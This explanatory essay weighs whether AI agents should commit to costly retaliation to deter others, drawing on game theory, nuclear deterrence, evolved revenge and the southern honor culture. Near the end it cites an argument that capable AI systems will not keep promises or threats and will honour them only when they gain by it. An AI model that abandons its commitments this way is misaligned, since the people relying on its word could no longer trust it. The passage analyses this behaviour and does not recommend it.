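# Should AI agents commit to costly retaliation to deter others?

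## Why an agent would commit to retaliation that costs it more than it gains

Deterrence means preventing an act by making others expect to lose more from it than they gain. Governments use it against invasion, courts use it against crime, and people with no court to turn to have often used it against their neighbors. Much of it depends on retaliation, which is usually costly for whoever carries it out. An agent can decide each time whether retaliating is worthwhile, or it can adopt a retaliation commitment, which is a policy, set in advance, to harm anyone who harms it, even when it would lose more than it gains at that moment. Strategists and economists have argued about such policies since the 1950s. The question now also concerns AI agents, which are programs that buy, negotiate or write code on someone's behalf, because a designer may be able to bind a program to a policy more firmly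 than most people can bind themselves.

### A threat that nobody believes

Take a customer who has left a $500 deposit with a supplier. The supplier can simply keep it. The customer's only answer is a lawsuit, which would cost the supplier $1,000. It would also cost the customer $800, counting the expense of fighting off the supplier's countersuit, and it would not bring the deposit back. (These figures are invented.)

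The analysis of such a case starts with the last decision, which is whether the customer sues. Once the deposit is gone, the customer loses $500 by doing nothing or $1,300 by suing, and so does nothing. The supplier can work this out beforehand, so it keeps the money. A stern warning changes little, because a customer who would never sue has just as much reason to issue one. Because of this credibility problem, the threat fails even though a lawsuit would cost the supplier twice the deposit.

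In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) examined threats of this kind, which the threatener does not want to carry out either before or after the event. The threatener may still want to be bound to the threat, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." Suppose the customer gives a third party a $1,000 bond, which it forfeits if the supplier keeps the deposit and the customer does not sue. After a theft, suing would cost the customer $800 and not suing would cost $1,000, so the customer would sue. The supplier, shown the contract, returns the deposit, because keeping it would gain $500 but lead to a $1,000 loss. By making one of its own options worse, the customer ends up $500 better off without going to court.

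Schelling also saw how such a contract can fail. The holder of the bond gets nothing if the customer sues, so he would cancel the contract for, say, $300, and the customer would gladly pay that to avoid an $800 lawsuit. A supplier who foresees this bargain keeps the deposit after all. A commitment therefore has to hold even when everyone who could release the agent from it wants to. Schelling's other devices include staking a reputation and delegating the threat to someone whose pay depends on carrying it out and who bears none of the further costs.

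Machines are another candidate. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a partly automatic system that the Soviet Union built, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If its sensors detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and the link to the leadership was down, the system passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. A person still had to decide, so even this system did not fully commit the Soviet Union to retaliating.

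An agent with many encounters ahead of it may still need a commitment device. It could fight the first few attackers to frighten off the rest, but the game theorist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that this is harder to justify than it looks. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes Selten's example, in which a chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 there and the rival earns 1. If the rival enters, each earns 2 if the chain shares the market and nothing if it starts a price war.

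In the twentieth town the chain has no later rival to deter, so it shares the market. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town cannot deter the last rival, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain earns 40. But if it had fought the first seven rivals, and that had kept out only the next nine, it would have earned 45 from those 16 towns alone. Selten called this conflict between the logic and the plausible course of action the chain-store paradox.

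Kreps and Wilson, and also Milgrom and Roberts, found in 1982 that a little doubt about what kind of chain the rivals face is enough to restore deterrence. If the rivals see a small chance that this chain profits from price wars or can only fight, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early, because each price war makes the remaining rivals more confident that they face the unusual kind. As Trockel explains, nearly all of them then stay out, and deterrence fails only near the end, when sharing the market earns the chain more than maintaining its reputation for fighting. An agent committed to retaliation actually is the kind that can only fight, so if its rivals know that, the last of them has as much reason to stay away as the first.

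### What the attacker has to believe

The attacker's side of this fits in one line. Let *g* be what the attacker gains from the attack, *L* what it loses if the victim retaliates, and *p* the chance, in the attacker's estimate, that retaliation will come. The attacker holds back if

*p* × *L* > *g*.

The supplier stands to gain $500 and to lose $1,000, so it returns the deposit if it thinks a lawsuit more likely than not.

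The important term is *p* because it stands for a belief, and a policy that potential attackers have never heard of does not change it. Such a policy deters nobody, but its owner still bears the losses from every act of retaliation. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, cite the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a doomsday device guarantees total destruction but cannot deter an enemy who does not know that it exists. Deterrence works only on predictors, meaning anyone who forecasts an agent's behavior and acts on the forecast. The supplier is a predictor, but a thief who never asks who owns the bag is not, so the owner's policy makes no difference to that thief.

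Some evidence suggests that handing a threat to a machine raises *p*. Schwartz and Horowitz asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Half read that President Putin would make the final decision, and half that a computer would launch automatically. Those who read about the computer put the chance of a nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points higher on average, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of the others. Two follow-up experiments, one on the public and one on 117 members of Parliament, used milder wording that left out who made the final decision, and Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for automation across all three "somewhat inconsistent." The responses are also opinions about an imaginary crisis. Still, we would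 expect the first result if people think a machine is less likely than a leader to relent.

A high *p* is not quite enough, because the attacker also cares about what happens if it behaves well. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, points out that the force of a threat depends on the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance without one. Suppose the supplier expects a 60% chance of a lawsuit if it keeps the deposit, but also a 20% chance if it gives the deposit back, because this customer is quarrelsome and careless with records. Keeping the deposit then adds only 40 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of $400, so the supplier keeps the money. Myerson concludes that an agent that wants to deter others should be as predictable as possible, both in retaliating when provoked and in holding back otherwise.

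### What the policy costs its owner

A commitment to retaliate benefits the victim if the attacks it prevents would have harmed the victim more than carrying out the retaliation does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent goes through 100 encounters and would suffer 20 attacks if it deterred nobody, each doing 5 units of harm. It loses 8 units each time it retaliates, including losses from counter-retaliation, which is retaliation against an act of retaliation. Three times in the 100 encounters, it retaliates by mistake, either against someone who did no wrong or over an accident. This agent can be compared with one that never retaliates and suffers all 20 attacks.

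| Share of attacks deterred | Harm avoided | Acts of retaliation | Cost of retaliation | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 3 | 24 | +76 |
| 90% | 90 | 5 | 40 | +50 |
| 50% | 50 | 13 | 104 | −54 |
| 0% | 0 | 23 | 184 | −184 |

The policy breaks even when it deters about 71% of attacks. If it deters only half, the agent ends up worse off than if it had never retaliated, because it now loses 13 units in each remaining attack, from the original harm plus the retaliation, instead of 5.

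Mistaken retaliation raises the share of attacks the policy must deter to break even. That share is 62% with no mistakes and 92% with ten, and with 13 or more the policy loses even if it deters every attack. The table counts only the agent's own costs, and a designer or regulator might well want to include the harm to people the agent wrongly punished.

The main danger in committing to retaliate is that some attackers will not be deterred by anything. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a state that makes backing down so costly for itself that it will fight even over things it does not much value. This can deter very effectively, but if a challenger cannot be deterred, the state has to fight a war it would otherwise have avoided by conceding. The paper proposes that a state instead commit only to a rule, set by law or run by an algorithm, for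 how it will signal its willingness to fight, and leave the decision to fight open. In the model, when a state cannot make backing down costly enough to rule out bluffing, this leaves the defender better off and makes war less likely.

Mistakes are a practical problem when it is hard to tell who did what. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a defender who may miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. It describes a 1998 investigation in which the US Department of Defense traced intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

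In their model, a defender does gain from committing in advance. If it commits to retaliate more readily after some kinds of evidence than it would if it decided on the spot, every potential attacker attacks less. But after some ambiguous signals it may do best to retaliate less than it otherwise would, because as real attacks become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. With the invented numbers, 3 of the agent's 23 acts of retaliation hit the wrong target if the policy deters nobody, and 3 out of 5 do if it deters 90% of attacks. An agent with a successful deterrent therefore has more reason to doubt any particular alarm, and a commitment to retaliate after every apparent attack doesn't account for this.

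### Extortion, proportion and the case for harshness

The devices that make a threat of retaliation believable work equally well for extortion. One of Schelling's examples is a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. Bloodshot eyes make his threat more believable, so he is more likely to get the money. One difference between the two uses is that a commitment to retaliate does no harm to someone who leaves the threatener alone, while a target of extortion loses whether or not they pay, and so has a reason to become known as someone who never pays. If both sides can bind themselves, they may end up in a commitment race, in which each tries to do so first.

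Threats that deter attacks are not always easy to distinguish from threats that win concessions. In the Estonian scenario, Russia's threat was meant to keep NATO from acting, which looks like deterrence, but it was also meant to make NATO abandon an ally and leave Russia with conquered land. Schwartz and Horowitz concede that one could classify it either way. The argument in this section supports retaliation commitments only for deterring attacks, not for winning concessions.

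Retaliation is disproportionate when it does more harm than the act it answers. The lawsuit over the deposit is disproportionate because it costs the supplier $1,000 for a theft of $500. The attacker's condition shows why deterrence tends to favor disproportionate penalties. A thief who steals money gains exactly what the victim loses, so retaliation of the same size makes *L* equal to *g*. Then *p* × *L* cannot exceed *g* even if retaliation is certain, unless the victim also recovers the money. If the thief sees only a one in ten chance of retaliation, the penalty has to be more than ten times the theft. But a proportionate penalty will deter a vandal who gets 1 unit of enjoyment from doing 5 units of damage, as long as the vandal sees more than a one in five chance of retaliation.

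Schelling wrote that a threat cannot be too large for the purpose of deterrence, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Its size is a fault only if it makes the threat hard to believe. The best argument for harshness, and a good one, is that a penalty terrible enough to deter everyone would never hurt anyone. Baliga and colleagues reach a related result in a model where giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence. Giving it a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because the defender will be tempted to use that weapon when it is unsure who attacked.

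The argument works only if the agent never retaliates by mistake. Suppose a harsher policy stops all 20 attacks, but the agent now loses 40 units each time it retaliates, because people who suffer more hit back harder. It avoids 100 units of harm but loses 120 through its three mistakes, which leaves it worse off than if it had never retaliated. The milder policy, which let two attacks through, left it 50 units better off. The defender in the model of Baliga and colleagues is partly protected against such mistakes because it can hold back when its evidence is weak, but an agent that has promised to retaliate whatever the evidence lacks that protection.

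Harsh retaliation also changes how attackers behave when it fails to deter them. Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that a threat of all-out retaliation gives an enemy who has decided to attack anyway every reason to begin with an all-out strike. If keeping $500 and keeping $5,000 would bring the same ruinous response, a supplier who means to cheat will keep the $5,000.

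An agent could also bind itself through the way it makes decisions, without an outside device such as a bond or a machine. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its situation, even if that policy now leaves it worse off. An ordinary agent that finds its deposit gone lets the matter drop, because it considers only what to do next. An updateless agent considers which policy it would have chosen before it handed the deposit over, given that the supplier might forecast its choice. If the supplier forecasts well, the best policy was to sue, so the agent sues even though the $800 no longer buys it anything. It judges a policy over all hundred encounters, so with the numbers in the table it would adopt this one if it expected to deter 90% of attacks and reject it if it expected to deter half. People seldom reason like this after a theft, but they do get angry,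 and McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi argue that the pleasure of revenge makes their threats believable in much the same way.

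## Human revenge as an evolved deterrent

People get angry without first working out which policy would be best, so if anger deters attacks, something other than foresight must have shaped it to do so. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, argue that natural selection did. A desire for revenge plays a part in 10% to 20% of homicides worldwide, and psychologists have often treated it as an illness, with forgiveness as the cure. The paper instead compares it to a cough, which is unpleasant but is one of the body's normal defenses.

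### What revenge teaches

The hypothesis is that people who struck back suffered less exploitation afterwards and so left more descendants. It relies on the welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight one person gives to another's welfare when deciding how to act. Someone whose ratio toward a neighbor is 1:2 counts the neighbor's welfare at half their own, and will take 1 unit for themselves even if the neighbor loses up to 2. Some of that weight comes from having a stake in how the neighbor fares, as relatives and friends do. The rest comes from fear of what the neighbor might do on finding out. Revenge increases this fear, which makes the aggressor more careful but no fonder of the avenger.

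Suppose an aggressor gains 2 units by harming someone, and the victim retaliates by imposing a loss of 3 on the aggressor. This deters the next attack only if the aggressor concludes that the victim would retaliate again. Onlookers can draw the same conclusion, so one act of revenge might deter many people. But they have to recognize that what they are planning resembles what provoked the victim last time, and believe that the victim is consistent.

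Diamond (1977) ran the clearest experiment on restraint that McCullough and colleagues describe. Male undergraduates wrote an essay, which an accomplice of the experimenter criticized harshly. A day later they could give the critic ten electric shocks, which were fake. Half of them believed the critic could then shock them back, and they gave weaker shocks than the others. So the prospect of retaliation can restrain people even when they are angry.

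Evidence that people take revenge partly to influence how others see them is more mixed. Felson found in 1982 that when two men argue in the street, a third person's presence doubles the chance of a physical fight. That fits a concern for reputation, although the third person can also encourage them to fight. In laboratory studies, victims retaliate more when an audience has seen the provocation, especially if the audience tells them they look weak, but not every study finds an effect of being watched.

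Revenge is also very widespread. Ericksen and Horton (1992) looked at 186 societies and found that in 90% of them, people either settled injuries between kin groups by feud or personal revenge, or had formally outlawed doing so. An evolved motive would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary good sense in places without courts, which makes the figure weak evidence about where the motive came from. A more direct test is whether avengers had more children, and studies of killers in two Amazonian societies found conflicting results.

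### When a victim should forgive

Retaliation risks counter-retaliation and can turn a useful friend into an enemy. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second system, which inhibits revenge when the relationship is worth more than the deterrence. A victim can also tolerate the harm or avoid the offender. Forgiving differs from both because the victim signals that the act did damage and that good relations can resume if it is not repeated.

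The choice should depend on two estimates, one of which is the future value of the relationship. In a study that followed people for 100 days after someone had harmed them, those who saw more value in the relationship forgave faster, even after the researchers allowed for how painful the offense was and whether the offender had apologized. Chimpanzees, wolves and several other animals also reconcile most often with valuable partners.

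Victims also estimate the risk that the offender will do it again. People forgive accidents more readily than deliberate harm, presumably because an accident isn't evidence of how the offender regards them. They also respond to apologies, but an admission of guilt without remorse or compensation can make them less forgiving. This makes sense if victims are estimating risk, since the bare admission only confirms that the harm was deliberate. Offenders do better with signals that are harder to fake than words, such as repeated favors, blushing or, in some feuding societies, handing over their weapons. Much of the human evidence comes from questionnaires, which record what people report feeling, not whether they would have retaliated.

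If victims are lenient about accidents, offenders can exploit them by staging accidents. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) models a similar problem about trust. In the model, a norm of accepting excuses works while people are patient and can't easily pass off selfishness as hardship. When people become less patient and excuses become easier to fake, only a norm of ignoring excuses can sustain cooperation. Similarly, a victim of repeated "accidents" may have to retaliate regardless of the excuse.

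### Anger as a way of being bound

The economists Jack Hirshleifer (1987) and Robert Frank (*Passions Within Reason*, 1988) saw anger as a way to make threats of costly retaliation credible. If suing would cost more than the deposit is worth, a calm customer lets the supplier keep it, but a furious one sues anyway because getting even matters more to them than the money. A supplier who knows the customer has a temper therefore returns the deposit. On this view, anger is useful because it makes people give little weight to the cost of retaliating.

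A calm customer has good reason to fake a temper, but Frank argued that people find it hard to control how their emotions show. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, think feelings are still a weaker guarantee than outside penalties. They imagine one bomber who wants to die out of rage, and who may falter at the last moment, and another who has already recorded a video announcing the attack. Others have more reason to expect the second bomber to go through with it, because he and his family would be ostracized if he backed out.

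Fessler and Quintelier also object to calling an emotion a commitment device, because the term splits a person into a planner and a separate self that the planner constrains. The objection seems right about people, who don't decide to have a temper, but it has less force when the commitment comes from natural selection, or from a designer who builds it into a program.

Anger also depends partly on how risky retaliation would be. Stronger men are more prone to anger than weaker ones. Women get angry as easily as men but attack less, and they face greater physical risk in a fight on average. McCullough and colleagues expect this pattern from a system that evolved to deter, because retaliation is riskier for weaker people. The human motive for revenge therefore falls well short of a commitment to retaliate whatever the risk.

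Nuclear war is the extreme case, because a country that has already suffered a devastating first strike can recover nothing by firing back. McDermott and colleagues argue in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* that enemies still expect retaliation because everyone recognizes the desire for revenge. They distinguish revenge from cooler, like-for-like retaliation. In their account, an avenger wants the other side to suffer whether or not anyone learns from it, and they think this indifference to consequences is what frightens an opponent.

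McDermott and colleagues use the idea that revenge evolved as a deterrent to explain why states station small groups of advisers on an ally's territory. The advisers could not hold off an invasion, but their deaths would make their own country angry enough to fight. Threats are less convincing when a provocation would not arouse such anger, and the example they give is President Obama's "red line" on chemical weapons in Syria, which was crossed without consequences. It can also be hard to convince an opponent that one is angry. Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he was furious enough to use nuclear weapons, but this does not appear to have worked.

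No leader has yet had to decide whether to answer a nuclear attack in kind, so the argument rests on what people would find plausible. McDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that leaders who assume every adversary is bent on revenge may miss chances to compromise with those who are not.

### Stubborn victims and thieves who learn

People usually learn to stop doing things that hurt them, yet they still take revenge, which often hurts the person taking it. *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014) and *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) use simulated agents to examine why. One agent, the thief, can steal from another, the victim, which can then punish the thief at a loss to itself. The agents learn by trial and error to repeat whatever has brought them rewards, and simulated evolution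 sets their initial inclinations.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the game. A theft moves 3 units from victim to thief. Punishing takes 1 unit from the victim and 5 from the thief, so a punished theft leaves the thief down 2 and the victim down 4. The pair meets 20 times, and an agent that learns gives up after three bad experiences.

| Thief | Victim | Thief's total | Victim's total |
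|---|---|---|---|
| Learns | Always punishes | −6 | −12 |
| Always steals | Learns | +45 | −63 |
| Always steals | Always punishes | −40 | −80 |
| Learns | Learns | −6 if the thief gives up first, +45 if the victim does | −12 if the thief gives up first, −63 if the victim does |

Each side does well by being stubborn against an opponent who learns, but both do badly if both are stubborn. When both learn, the result depends on who gives up first. Learning to persist is harder for the victim, because a successful thief is rewarded immediately, while a victim who punishes loses 1 unit immediately and benefits only later, when further thefts do not happen. It is hard to connect that later benefit to the punishment by trial and error, so a victim with no inborn taste for punishing tends to give up.

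Suppose some victims are born with a bias toward punishing that is too strong to unlearn. Against thieves who learn, they lose 12 units, while an ordinary victim may lose 63, so these victims become more common. Thieves then do better to keep learning, because a stubborn thief loses 40 units to these victims and a learning thief loses only 6. Learning also lets a thief keep robbing anyone who does not punish. Morris and colleagues stress this advantage of flexibility when opponents are diverse. In simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues, evolution produced this combination of thieves who learn and victims who cannot unlearn their bias toward punishing. Human participants behaved in a similar way.

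The result depends on thieves being able to learn. If stubborn thieves had become common first, the same reasoning would favor victims who give in. Against a stubborn thief, a victim loses 60 units by never punishing and 80 by always punishing. With these numbers, always punishing is better than never punishing as long as fewer than about 70% of thieves are stubborn. Punishment also needs time to work. If the thief and victim meet only three times, the thief has no chance to apply the lesson, and a victim who punishes loses 12 units instead of 9.

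A reputation for retaliating can deter attackers who have had few dealings with the target, because they can learn from what happened to others. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021) uses a model to show that costly retaliation can evolve when potential attackers can find out, at some cost, whom their target has recently punished.

### Doubts about the design

Several scholars who commented on the article by McCullough and colleagues accept that people retaliate and that this sometimes deters, but doubt that a special system evolved for it. Dellis and Spurrett think a general tendency to return good for good and harm for harm would explain the same facts. They would be more convinced by evidence such as patients with brain damage who still return favors but have lost the urge to return injuries, and the article offers no such cases. Aureli and Schaffner point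 out that monkeys take revenge too, sometimes on an aggressor's relatives. They suggest that emotions left over from past encounters can take the place of elaborate calculation. Both objections concern the mechanism behind revenge, and even a simple mechanism could have deterrence as its function.

In *Payback without Bookkeeping*, Wiegman challenges the view that revenge originally evolved to correct people who show too little regard for the avenger. That kind of revenge requires the avenger to tell deliberate harm from accidents. Few species have shown that they can, so it could hardly be older than the primates. Yet rats defend their territories in ways that look a lot like payback.

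Wiegman uses a model called the war of attrition, in which two animals compete for something and the first to quit loses it. Both avoid a long fight if intruders normally yield to residents. But that custom lasts only if residents will keep fighting an intruder who refuses to yield, even when the fight harms them more than the territory benefits them. A motive for payback could have started as this readiness to persist, and selection could have adapted it for deterrence later. If so, the motive's great age is evidence that holding on to territory was advantageous, but only weak evidence that hunting down an offender afterwards was.

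Experiments raise a different problem, which is that people may punish for reasons other than deterrence. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six games with small sums of money. Usually another player could take 20 pence, and the participant could then pay 10 pence to destroy 30 pence of that player's money. In one game a computer decided whether the other player took the money. Deterrence gives no reason to punish in that game, but a participant might still do so to make the person who gained at their expense suffer.

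Only 15 people made all twelve decisions exactly as a deterrent motive would predict, and 11 made them exactly as a revenge motive would. Another 265 punished only where it narrowed a gap in earnings, and 873 never punished. Matching all twelve decisions is a strict test, and about two in five participants fitted no pattern. But when Claessens and colleagues allowed for occasional slips, never punishing was still the most common pattern, followed by punishing only to narrow a gap in earnings.

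Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the games were anonymous and played only once, so nobody could earn a reputation or deter future mistreatment. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* compares such experiments to showing that men are attracted to women who take birth control pills, which would not prove that attraction didn't evolve for reproduction. This reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because defenders can explain any pointless revenge as a mechanism misfiring in modern conditions. McCullough and colleagues acknowledge that their rivals, who think people evolved to punish for the good of the group, could make the same argument.

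It is also uncertain whether punishment reforms the person punished. *Punishment*, a 2019 review by Raihani and Bshary, notes that in most experiments where cooperation is higher when punishment is an option, those punished cannot retaliate. Counter-retaliation is the most important drawback of a policy of revenge, so these results probably make such a policy look better than it is.

### How much this supports a chosen policy

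An evolved avenger, like an updateless agent, follows a policy that does well on average, but the two differ in which encounters count and what doing well means. Natural selection favored whatever left more descendants than the existing alternatives across past encounters, probably in small groups without police where people met repeatedly. An updateless agent chooses a policy based on its own goals and its beliefs about the encounters it may face.

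People can still retaliate in anger when conditions have changed and retaliation no longer deters anyone. For example, they shout at a driver who cut them off and whom they will never see again. The driver did not forecast their reaction and will not remember it, so an updateless agent with accurate beliefs would not retaliate if nobody else were watching. A designer who copied human anger into an AI agent would be copying a policy suited to villages, and the agent might then use it among thousands of strangers.

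The human motive for revenge also has limits, and forgiveness is the main one. Beckerman, an anthropologist who commented on the article, describes three circles of people. Within the family, violent revenge is forbidden. Between neighboring groups, rules often limit it, and the aim is to even the score so that both sides can go back to trading and marrying; "an eye for an eye" meant that the matter was then closed. People retaliate disproportionately, trying to crush the offender, only against outsiders, with whom they have no good relations to save. Feuding groups do not always stop at an even score, and even two players who only return each other's bad moves can get stuck in a cycle that more forgiving strategies avoid.

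How forgiving a motive should be depends on whether too much revenge or too much forgiveness does more harm. Barclay, another commentator, suggests that frequent exploitation would favor erring toward revenge, while valuable long-term cooperation would favor erring toward forgiveness. An updateless agent could adopt similar conditions, since a policy can include exceptions for accidents and for offenders who make amends. The evolutionary evidence is limited, but it supports a conditional readiness to retaliate much better than it supports unconditional retaliation.

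AI systems may not acquire anything like this motive. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human honor is an accident of how evolution works. The benefits of a good reputation come only in the distant future, and a tendency to keep one's word just when one's reputation depends on it was hard to evolve. A general dislike of cheating was easier. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI model during training, need not produce the same dislike. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to get the useful effects of honor in some other way, without the rest of it.

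Their argument is about promises, but it seems to apply to revenge too, because someone who makes a threat may also later want to abandon it. They allow that weaker systems might keep deals if training has taught them to talk like honorable people. Similarly, a system that has learned to talk like a vengeful person might act like one. If they are right, a more capable AI would retaliate only when it expected to gain by it. Like the calm customer, it would need something other than anger to make its threats believable.

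## Honor in the American South and in herding societies

Some societies demand retaliation and others discourage it. An evolved taste for revenge cannot explain this difference, because it would be common to people everywhere. In an honor culture, people must answer insults and injuries themselves or lose standing. The best-known explanation of how such cultures arise is in *Culture of Honor* (1996), a book by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen about violence among white men in the American South. They think the southern honor code began as a deterrent against theft.

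### Why a herder would fight over an insult

Thieves can drive off a herder's whole wealth in one night, but they can't carry away a farmer's land. Herders also tend to live far from police and courts. In the attacker's condition given earlier, stealing a herd brings a large gain *g*, and without courts the thief's expected loss, *p* × *L*, depends almost entirely on what the herder will do. A reputation for violence protects the herd by raising that expected loss.

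*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) traces the southern code to settlers from the borderlands of Britain, where people had kept herds through centuries of lawlessness and clan rule. The settlers moved to a frontier where law enforcement was inadequate, corrupt or too far away. According to a North Carolina proverb, every man "should be sheriff on his own hearth."

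This account also explains why men would fight over trifles. The whole neighborhood can see how a herder responds to an insult, whereas few people see how he responds to a theft. If he lets an insult pass, his neighbors lower their estimate of *p*, and his cattle become less safe. A beating is disproportionate retaliation for a rude remark, but the man who gives it is trying to protect his livelihood. A later section describes simulations of honor cultures with weak police that are based on the same reasoning.

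The main evidence from crime statistics is that white men in the South have higher homicide rates than white men in the North only for killings that arise from arguments or other conflicts, not for killings during another felony, such as a robbery or burglary. If southerners were simply more violent, both kinds should be more common. Cohen and Nisbett found a similar pattern in national surveys. Southern white men were no more likely than northerners to endorse violence in general, but they were more likely to agree that a man may kill to defend his house and to approve of a man punching a drunk who had bumped into him and his wife.

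Other explanations for southern violence include the heat, poverty and the history of slavery. Cohen and colleagues accept that there is evidence for each and argue only that honor is the best single explanation. Some of the cases they cite are hard to explain without honor. A Dallas detective recalled murders that began with an argument over a ten-cent record on a jukebox. According to a 1934 account, juries in much of the South would not convict a killer who had been insulted and had warned the victim to take the insult back or make amends. These juries treated carrying out a conditional threat as a defense.

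This evidence shows that many southern men were ready to retaliate. It is much weaker evidence that their readiness deterred anyone, because each of these killings followed an insult that the threat of violence had failed to prevent. The homicide figures would look the same whether fear of a violent response kept many other people polite or had no effect. A test of the theory's central claim would compare how often livestock were stolen from men with and without a reputation for retaliating.

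The herds are also mostly gone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the code survives because men who do not fight back lose the respect of their peers. If so, a southern man may still have a good reason to retaliate even where doing so no longer protects his property.

### Experiments with an insult

To see how southerners respond to an insult, Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments on white male students at the University of Michigan. They counted a student as southern if he had lived in the South for at least six years. The experimenters sent each student down a narrow hallway on the pretext of handing in a questionnaire. An accomplice working at a file cabinet there slammed the drawer shut, bumped the student with his shoulder and called him an asshole. Students in the control group made the same walk undisturbed.

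In the first experiment, with 83 students, observers judged 65% of the insulted northerners, but only 15% of the insulted southerners, to be more amused than angry. The students then wrote an ending to a story in which a man at a party twice makes a pass at another man's fiancée and then tries to kiss her. The second experiment, with 173 students, measured hormones in saliva before and after the bump.

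The third experiment, with 148 students, included a game of "chicken." Shortly after the insult, a second accomplice, 6 feet 3 inches tall and 250 pounds, strode down the middle of a hallway where tables along the wall left room for only one person. The experiment measured how close the student came to him before stepping aside.

| Measure | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
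|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol, a stress hormone | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which the student gave way | 37 in. | 108 in. | 59 in. | 75 in. |

Insulted southerners also had firmer handshakes, and a man who met them briefly afterwards rated them as more domineering. When that man had seen the insult, they guessed that he thought they were less manly, but northerners in the same position did not.

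Several other measures showed no effect. Insulted southerners did not see more hostility in photographs of faces, expect more fights in ambiguous stories, or volunteer for stronger electric shocks to prove their toughness. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an insult prepares southerners to respond to further affronts without making them hostile in general.

Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT*, a blog post that compares a textbook's summary of the experiments with the original article, finds the evidence weaker. The textbook reports that insulted southerners showed a flash of anger, but the difference in anger in the first experiment was small enough to be chance, and the later experiments did not confirm it. Southerners were, however, reliably less amused. The hormone results only just passed the usual test of significance, and because the article reports more than two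 dozen measures, one or two would probably pass even if the insult had made no difference. The result for the story was stronger, but the ambiguous stories in the second experiment produced nothing similar.

By this reckoning, only the game of chicken gave a clear result, and according to Replication Index there are no known attempts to replicate it. The post also criticizes Cohen and colleagues for interpreting why some measures showed an effect and others didn't, when some of those differences may be noise. This criticism seems fair. The experiments are decent evidence that an insult affects southern students more than northern ones, but weak evidence about the details.

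Witnesses made little difference to how aggressively the southerners behaved in the experiments, although a man who retaliates to protect his reputation has more reason to do so when someone has seen the insult. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to their design, because the witnesses were strangers whom the students would never meet again. The large man in the hallway behaved rudely too, but he was not the man who had insulted the students. If an insult makes people readier to confront whoever comes next, third parties suffer some of the harm, and confronting them does not deter the original offender.

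The table also contains the experiments' only hint of deterrence. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside for the large man at 108 inches, well before the northerners did. This extra distance accounts for nearly half of the gap between insulted and uninsulted southerners. Cohen and colleagues mention that southern politeness may be a way of avoiding conflict, and people who expect a violent response to rudeness would learn to be careful. But the courtesy may just be good manners, and nobody tested which explanation is right.

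Later researchers mostly divided the states into honor states and others, which put Oregon in the same class as Alabama. Newer measures score all 50 states on a scale, using signs such as military enlistment, gun laws, attitudes to guns and the number of executions. These scores predict differences in homicide and suicide rates. *Observing the Southern US Culture of Honor Using Large-Scale Social Media Analysis* (2024) reports that internet users from the South also show more of the traits that the theory predicts. This evidence helps establish that the regional difference is real, but it does not measure how many insults or thefts a reputation for violence prevented.

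### The descendants of herders

If herding produces honor cultures, the American South should be one example among many. Cao, Enke and colleagues tested this worldwide in *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* (2025). For 1,127 ethnic groups in a worldwide atlas, they calculated what share of each group's living came from herd animals such as cattle, sheep and camels before industrialization. They matched these figures to the languages people speak in each place today, so the measure accounts for migration. Then they counted deadly clashes in each language group's territory from 1989 to 2016, excluding wars between states.

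Comparing groups within the same country removes the influence of national laws and wealth. Among about 7,000 such groups, those whose ancestors relied more on herding had more conflict. The effect is modest. Groups one standard deviation higher in ancestral herding, a fairly ordinary difference, had about 0.13 more clashes on average over the period studied. Many of the clashes were small, and the median one involving government forces killed two people.

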